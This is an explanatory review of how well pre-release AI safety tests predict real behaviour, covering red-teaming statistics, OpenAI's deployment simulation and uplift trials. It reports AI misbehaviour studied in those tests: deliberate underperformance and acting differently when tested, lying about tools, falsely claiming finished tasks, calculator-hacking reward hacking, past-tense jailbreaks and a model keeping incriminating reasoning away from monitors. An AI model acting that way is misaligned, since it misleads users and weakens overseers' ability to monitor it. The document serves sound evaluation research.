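The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *evaluation gap* for the failure of pre-release tests to predict reliably how useful or risky a system will be in practice. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report describes three causes of the gap.

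Some tests do not measure what their developers claim, for example because a model can use a shortcut to find the answer to a multiple-choice question. A model may also deliberately underperform, or behave differently because it recognises the test.

Even a sound test may not predict how a model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed.

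The third cause is that testers cannot anticipate every way a system might fail. For example, some models that refused a harmful request answered it when the user rephrased it in the past tense. Bengio and colleagues add that failing to find risks does not show that they are low, particularly when testers have little time or limited access to the model.

The gap is similar to the loss of accuracy when a clinical score moves to a new hospital. Wessler and colleagues could calculate the clinical loss because many validations reported results from both settings. Bengio and colleagues could cite individual studies, but they had no comparable collection of paired results to calculate a typical loss for AI from.

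### How many clean trials a rare harm needs

Simple arithmetic shows how much uncertainty remains after a safety test finds no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour.

Suppose a model causes harm in a share p of trials, and that the trials are independent. The chance that one trial is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that all n trials are clean is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, testers need enough trials that a model with rate p would have only a 5% chance of a clean result:

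(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3, a result called the *rule of three*. After n clean trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, and ruling out a rate of p takes about 3/p clean trials.

For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 trials, p is 0.001 and testers need about 3 / 0.001 = 3,000 trials without the harm (2,995 by the exact formula). For a harm that occurs once in 10 million, they need about 30 million. At that rate, the harm would still occur about 100 times a week in a service that handled a billion requests a week.

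The last column of the table gives the chance that a test with 520 prompts, the size of the popular AdvBench set, would find nothing.

| True rate of harm | Clean trials needed to rule it out | Chance that 520 trials are all clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | 99.995% |

None of the 66 low-risk patients in the Wake Forest trial had an event, but by the same rule their true event rate could have been about 5%. In AIR 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet refused all of the roughly 90 self-harm prompts. Yu and colleagues report its weighted frequency as zero, but by this rule its true failure rate on such prompts could be as high as 3.3%. That is above the 2.2% observed for Haiku, so the test does not show that Sonnet was safer.

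If one trial in the 1-in-1,000 example fails, testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same limit. Comparing two models takes even more trials. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts, the chance is 23%.

Trials are often not independent either, because testers write many prompts as variations on one idea. If prompts come in groups of ten and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, each prompt provides about 0.53 times as much information as an independent one (1 / (1 + 9 × 0.1)). A test that needs 2,995 independent trials would then need roughly 5,700. Asking the same question five times has a similar effect. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic says that four of 328 prompts produced a harmful response, but testers had sampled five responses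 to each prompt, so the figures do not give the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

More trials cannot fix an unrepresentative set of prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real requests to chatbots, and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. This is unsurprising, since most people do not ask chatbots for help with crimes. The benchmarks may still resemble what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Without evidence that the test resembles real use, even 30 million trials without a failure give no upper bound on the rate of harm after release.

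Kaur thinks a safety benchmark can support some claims and not others, and that testers can calculate which before they begin. Kaur therefore accepts many criticisms of these benchmarks but disagrees with critics who conclude that they are close to worthless. Suppose testers want to know whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. Finding no harmful responses to 520 independent prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is substantial evidence for it. If they want to know whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate and is very weak evidence.

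Kaur adds that at a failure rate of 1%, a result with no failures carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with one failure. Both results favour the safer model, because a model with a 1% failure rate would be expected to fail about five times in 520 trials.

Skilled attackers can provide evidence more efficiently than a longer list of prompts. Suppose a team's full attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models (its sensitivity) and 10% of acceptably safe ones (its false-positive rate). If the attack fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. But the team can measure the attack's sensitivity only on models it already knows are unsafe, and Kaur says that developers almost never report this figure. If an expert makes a hundred attempts and learns from each failure, the attempts together count as one trial.

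Kaur compares current AI testing with early drug approvals, when regulators treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, regulators kept using trials but required them to be large enough to support companies' claims. Kaur doubts that any practical benchmark could be large enough for the rarest harms. With a practical limit of 100,000 trials, a test with no failures could rule out only rates above about 1 in 33,000. Kaur recommends that developers who are worried about rarer harms say so openly and rely on other kinds of evidence.

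## Forecasts of AI misbehaviour checked against real use, 2026

Bengio and colleagues had no paired results from tests and real use to show how far off AI scores typically are. OpenAI has since published such results for its own models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted how often new versions of ChatGPT's model would misbehave in 20 ways, then checked the predictions against real use, drawing on about 1.3 million conversations in all.

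### How deployment simulation works

The method, called *deployment simulation*, replays real conversations with a model that is not yet in use. Suppose OpenAI wants to know how often GPT-5.4 will lie about its tools, such as by inventing a search result. Researchers take a random sample of conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2, and remove details that identify the users. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and GPT-5.4 writes the next reply. A third model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades that reply. If the grader flags 200 of 100,000 replies for lying about tools, the predicted rate is 200 per 100,000.

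An automated audit also searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The researchers add any that matter to their list, then freeze the grading instructions and the predicted rates. After the release, they apply the same instructions to real conversations with GPT-5.4 to measure the production rate, which is how often users encountered each behaviour.

Eleven of the 20 categories are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Because the sample is random, each kind of request appears in it about as often as in real use, so the researchers don't need weights like those Yu and colleagues took from WildChat.

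The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it can miss harms that build up as a user and a new model respond to each other. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

### Predicted and actual rates

The researchers made predictions for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The table shows eight of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies. The first column of figures is also the simple forecast a developer would make by assuming that nothing will change.

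| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

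The simulation's clearest success was in predicting lying about tools, which became three times as common, almost exactly as forecast. It did less well on the 11 categories of disallowed content, where its predictions add up to about 220 incidents per 100,000 replies but the actual total was about 310.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all 60 predictions (20 categories for each of three releases). If the true rate was 15 per 100,000, a typical prediction might have been 10 or 22.5. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a rise from 1 to 10 the same as a rise from 10 to 100.

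That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. The published GPT-5.4 rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing would change, with a median error of about 1.5-fold for both.

### Predicting the direction of change

A simulation is more useful if a developer can use it to predict which behaviours are about to become more common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, *Challenging Prompts*, a set of real conversations chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. This test covers nine of the disallowed-content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these 13 cases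 (92%), and *Challenging Prompts* did so in seven (54%).

Three of the adversarial prompts' six mistakes were ties on extremism, where no model failed any prompt and the test therefore could not predict a change in either direction. Excluding extremism, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in nine of ten cases and the adversarial prompts in seven. For changes smaller than 1.5-fold, the simulation was right in eight of 14 cases and the adversarial prompts in nine.

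A developer also cannot know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, only which ones the simulation predicts will change that much. The simulation predicted such a change in 12 of the 27 cases and was right about the direction in 10 of them. This is still a good record, though the cases are few and come from closely related models.

The forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes the 92% to the GPT-5.4 study, but that figure pools all three releases. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, and the adversarial prompts got two right. The other nine cases come from retrospective studies, in which the researchers ran the simulation after the model was in use.

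### Three hypotheses registered in advance

For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered their predictions, filing them publicly with the hypotheses and statistical tests on 6 March 2026. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new predictions on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. They did not look at the production rates until 21 April, so the outcomes could not have influenced the new predictions. But the main results do not come from predictions made entirely before release.

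Even the first version of the registration may have been filed slightly late. Williams and colleagues say they filed it before the release, but they began measuring production rates on 12 March, which they say was seven days after the release. That puts the release on 5 March, the same date as OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied the model. A short delay would matter little, since the registration still came before all the conversations used to test it.

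Their first hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change. To compare the two, they scored each prediction by how probable it made the observed outcome:

loss = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

where p is the predicted rate and q is the actual rate. A lower loss is better. The simulation had a lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the results did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66).

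A few categories largely decided this result, because the formula gives more weight to common behaviours. The simulation gained most on lying about tools, which it predicted accurately, but lost slightly more on fabricated facts, where it predicted a large fall and the rate rose. It also did worse on calculator hacking, which left it clearly behind. Across the other 17 categories combined, the two methods were almost level.

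Williams and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which makes a forecast of no change hard to improve on. The simulation came closer to the observed rate than that forecast did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine.

The second hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the adversarial prompts. The simulation had a lower loss in six of nine categories and a lower average loss (p = 0.047). The researchers say this result should not count as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the adversarial-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. They also corrected GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which they had entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table shows how often the simulation had the lower loss at each stage.

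| Predictions | Compared with no change | Compared with adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed 6 March | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Filed 20 April | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Filed 20 April, after corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The adversarial prompts were also a weak point of comparison. They do not produce rates, so the researchers converted their results by fitting a line for each category through data from only three earlier models. For help with non-violent crime, this gave an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. On the same nine categories, assuming no change in rates would have beaten the adversarial prompts by nearly as much as the simulation did.

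The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies. An audit of roughly 700,000 real conversations found none, which is consistent with the hypothesis. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of this size, and almost certainly at least ten times. The conclusion assumes the audit detects every new behaviour that appears ten times or more.

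The evidence for that assumption is limited. The audit would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release, but that was a fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a more demanding test of a different monitor, which rates the severity of misbehaviour by coding agents from 0 to 4. When researchers removed a category's description from the monitor's instructions, to imitate an unknown behaviour, the monitor gave a 3 to fewer than half of the cases it would normally rate 3. It still gave 95% of those cases at least a 2, but human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4.

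### The 21-fold miss on calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for information. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI classes it as *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to earn a good score in training without doing what its developers wanted.

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a decrease, but the rate rose. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of only about three. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far developers can rely on the method in its current form.

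An error like this can arise in two ways. The conversations may have changed between the two releases, or the model may behave differently in the simulation than in the real product. To separate the two, the researchers ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations that users had really had with GPT-5.4. If A is the predicted rate from the old conversations, B the simulated rate from the new ones, and C the actual rate, then

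A / C = (A / B) × (B / C)

A and B come from the same model and simulated environment, so A / B shows the effect of changed conversations. B and C come from the same model and kind of conversation, so B / C shows the effect of an unfaithful environment. Suppose A is 10 per 100,000, B is 15 and C is 30. The prediction is then too low by a factor of 3, which is the product of a factor of 1.5 from changed conversations and a factor of 2 from the environment. The two errors can also partly cancel, as when A is 10, B is 15 and C is 12.

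For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfectly faithful, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their software differed from the system that serves real users, and they say they have since fixed this. Such a difference would be easier to correct than a change in what users ask, although a model that depends on live web pages or files is hard to test realistically with any software.

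Changes in the conversations had a smaller effect, which newer data might reduce further. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, about six weeks before the GPT-5.4 ones began. The researchers found that rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. But OpenAI changes its models' standing instructions between releases, so not all of this variation comes from users.

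### How this compares with medicine

A change in users' conversations is like a change in case mix for a clinical score. TIMI's case mix changed greatly when doctors took the score from drug trials to emergency departments. ChatGPT's users changed much less between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In Wessler and colleagues' terms, this was closer to validation on later patients from the same hospital, where clinical scores lost the least performance. The small error from changed conversations therefore does not show how well the method would work for a new product or a new group of users.

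An unfaithful environment is more like a change in measurement, such as a new troponin test or a different assessor, which can give the same patient a different HEART score. The comparison is imperfect because an unfaithful environment changes what the model does, while a new test only changes what the doctor sees.

AI researchers can replay the new conversations with the same model and see directly how much of the error remains. Doctors cannot send a patient through the emergency department again under different conditions, so Gulati and colleagues could only estimate the effect of case mix indirectly.

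### Whether models can tell that they are being tested

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could make a safety score misleading if the model behaves better during tests than afterwards. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They had another copy check whether the original model had written in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test. They also looked for *metagaming*, any reasoning about how the model's work will be monitored or graded.

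| Source of conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

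The copy of GPT-5.2 easily recognised the traditional tests, partly from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file labelled as a solution. The real conversations it misclassified as tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The first measure shows that a model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it was thinking about being tested while it worked. GPT-5.2 identified nearly all the AIME problems as tests, but rarely reasoned about grading while solving them. In scheming tests, it mentioned being tested in more than a quarter of cases. Monitors also judged that thoughts about being tested affected its decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations.

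Models showed slightly less evaluation awareness in the simulation than in real use on all three measures. One explanation, from a reply to a reader's comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, is that models sometimes suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. This seems to happen less in simulations that do not imitate the tools. If so, the lower rate is partly another sign that the simulated environment does not match real use.

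These results remove one reason to distrust the simulation's predictions. However, two of the three measures detect awareness only when the model writes it down, so they would miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it.

### Simulating agents that use tools

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. A coding agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and services that keep changing. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the harms the test is meant to predict, such as deleted data.

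Williams and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to the company's coding agent, Codex. To make the responses realistic, they gave GPT-5.4 the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services.

They then showed another model, the judge, pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the extra information, the simulated record was mistaken for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. The researchers had refined their instructions to both models over eight rounds, so a new judge might do better.

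Because a realistic-looking record can still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour, the researchers also checked the rates. They simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks and found rates similar to those in real use. They also published predictions for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, but the paper has no production rates to compare them with. The evidence for agents therefore shows that the simulated environment can be faithful, but does not yet show that the method can predict how a new model will behave in it.

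### Using public conversations instead

Because outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's private conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to make them public. These conversations took place in 2023 and 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Predictions from WildChat had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for predictions from recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful for such old data, but an outsider relying on it would often choose the wrong model.

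Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's grader uses to detect deception. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report higher figures for the same comparison, 3.6-fold with the reasoning and 4.0-fold without it. They cover five models instead of three, adding GPT-5 and the older o3, and attribute such differences to the extra models. They also use 19 categories instead of 20, adding biological risk but leaving out evaluation awareness and sexual content involving minors.

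Sheahan and Carroll report that errors with WildChat were about 37 times as large in six categories as in the others. They consider these six, which include lying about tools and falsely claiming to work in the background, the most relevant to agents. The 37-fold figure is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6-fold for misalignment as a whole, since six of the eight misalignment categories in the post are on the agentic list. Presumably the two figures use different kinds of average, and a few very large errors dominate the larger one.

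The poor results for agents are not surprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. But when tested on WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the behaviour did not exist when users wrote those messages.

Sheahan and Carroll also used public data to compare models from different developers. They generated replies from 15 models made by four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models they could also rank with Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents test conversations, the two rankings were nearly identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). They warn that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may favour other OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI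 model. They had no production rates from the other companies, so they could not check either ranking against real use.

### How external the validation is

Williams and colleagues tested frozen predictions on new conversations with a new model, which is more testing than most AI scores have had. But the same developer built the method, chose the categories, ran the grader and measured the outcomes, and all the models in the main study belong to one family. In medicine, the equivalent would be a score's developers validating it on later patients at their own hospital.

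The conversations also leave out much of how people use OpenAI's models. The main study excluded business customers, software that connects to the models directly, coding agents, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People may be more likely to choose a temporary chat for a sensitive subject, so rates of misbehaviour in those chats could differ.

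Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison consistent, but it can hide the grader's errors. Suppose a model deceives users in 100 of every 100,000 replies and the grader misses half of these cases. The predicted and measured rates could both be 50 per 100,000, and the prediction would look perfect although the true rate is twice as high.

OpenAI had checked the graders for earlier reports, but they still make mistakes. OpenAI says the software that removes personal details from conversations may cause the graders to wrongly flag facts as fabricated. Fabricated facts was the category in which the GPT-5.4 simulation's performance fell most. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 scored worse than GPT-5.4 for hate on the adversarial prompts because of requests to translate offensive text, which OpenAI's policies allow.

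Graders that read a model's reasoning may also become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Some of the fall could therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed, although OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra is better behaved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

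A replication by another developer, with its own models and graders, would be much stronger evidence than further studies by OpenAI. Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to test how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour. Such tests would also help show whether WildChat works unusually well for OpenAI because its conversations came from older OpenAI models.

In April 2026, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.5 would violate its harassment policy in about 56 of every 100,000 replies. By July it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 predictions with the model's behaviour in real use, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The new simulation predicted 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, and showed no significant difference from GPT-5.5 in that category. Most of the apparent fall from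 56 to 8.6 therefore probably came from the change in the simulation.

The revised simulation seems more faithful. When OpenAI used it to replay GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error for disallowed content was 1.2-fold. This tested only the environment, since neither the model nor the conversations were new. OpenAI also predicted that sexual content would be about 40% more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, and poor responses on mental health about 40% less common. It tested each category at a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories, so one of these differences could easily be due to chance. OpenAI says it will prioritise making such predictions checkable in future reports, which would require keeping the old measurements alongside any new ones.

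## Trials of what people achieve with AI, and whether scores change release decisions, 2025 to 2026

Deployment simulation can forecast what a model will write, but not what people will achieve with it. Researchers have studied what people achieve with AI through randomised trials with members of the public, experienced programmers and laboratory novices. In the main trials, people gained little or nothing measurable from models with high benchmark scores, though developers have since released much better models. The only evidence on whether scores change developers' decisions to train or release models comes from individual cases.

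### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 British adults to imagine having the symptoms described in a written scenario, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups completed 600 scenarios in late summer and autumn 2024.

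The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models.

| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which means it named one in a little under half of cases.

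Information was lost both from participants to models and from models to participants. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, participants left important symptoms out of their first message. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of all conversations, but participants included at most half of these correct suggestions in their final answers. The models typically suggested about two conditions, of which about a third were correct, and participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

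Benchmark scores did not predict this. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, that covered the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario, and the two sets of results were largely uncorrelated. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they had difficulty with different scenarios.

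The participants were not ill, and each earned only £2.25, so people with real symptoms might take more care. All three models are also out of date. But when given the full scenario, they already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, so a newer model could not improve much on that. It would have to be better at getting people to mention symptoms they left out and at making its main suggestion clear. Bean and colleagues are unsure whether higher benchmark scores will lead to those improvements.

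### Experienced programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomised tasks instead of people. The researchers work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 developers, who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years, and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut task time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

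The developers in Becker and colleagues' trial mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had announced that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 62% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which uses automatic tests to check fixes for 500 real software problems. The developers were harder to help because they already knew their code well, and their projects had quality standards that such tests may not capture.

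This result is probably out of date for newer models. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, although the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time with AI (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours, and AI halves the time for five of them but does nothing for the rest. AI then saves 25 hours in 100, or 25%. If the programmer holds back three of those five tasks, the measured saving falls to ten hours in 70, or 14%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an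 hour to $50, which probably put off more people. METR believes that AI sped up programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but cannot say by how much.

Asking people how much AI helps them is a poor substitute for measuring it. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring of 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI and to produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. The developers in Becker and colleagues' study had misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points, and METR's own staff, who knew this, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR was able to check the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

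A later design avoids asking anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is direct evidence that a better model can help people more, but it comes from a pilot with one task, which resembles a benchmark problem because a script's speed is easy to measure. The design also cannot show how either group would have done without AI.

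### More code, but not as much more software

Finishing a programming task sooner does not necessarily mean that users get more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Commits, which are saved changes to code, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% with interactive agents added, and by 180% with autonomous agents as well. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

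They attribute the difference to work that people still have to do. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. In a standard economic formula with that elasticity, and with equal weights for simplicity,

output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of coding, H is the amount of other human work, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If coding rises by 180%, to 2.8, and human work stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise it by no more than 26%.

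The study was not randomised, and developers may adopt AI tools when they are about to write more code anyway. But Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern at 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Coding became more productive, but output did not rise to match. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

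In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most developers who had been using it in Anthropic's coding tool went back to Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard treated this as a natural experiment. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written summary of Hua's paper, projects accepted these developers' code at nearly the same rate as before. Adopting a coding agent had made a much larger difference than the choice of model.

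Hua's result is compatible with METR's pilot. Opus 4.8 is newer than the pilot's Opus 4.6, so developers may have lost less by switching to it. A few weeks is also a short time, and others had to review the code before a project accepted it. A benchmark score may therefore predict how quickly someone finishes a well-defined task much better than how much finished work an organisation produces.

High scores do not guarantee good work from the latest models either. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities.

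### Novices in a laboratory

Some developers set capability thresholds for help with biological weapons and use biology benchmarks as part of their evidence. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether good benchmark results mean that a model can help beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants attempted five tasks representing skills with both medical and harmful uses.

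The researchers chose the models for their scores on biology benchmarks, where leading models outperform experts. But only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

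Other results suggest that AI helped modestly. On one of the core tasks, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

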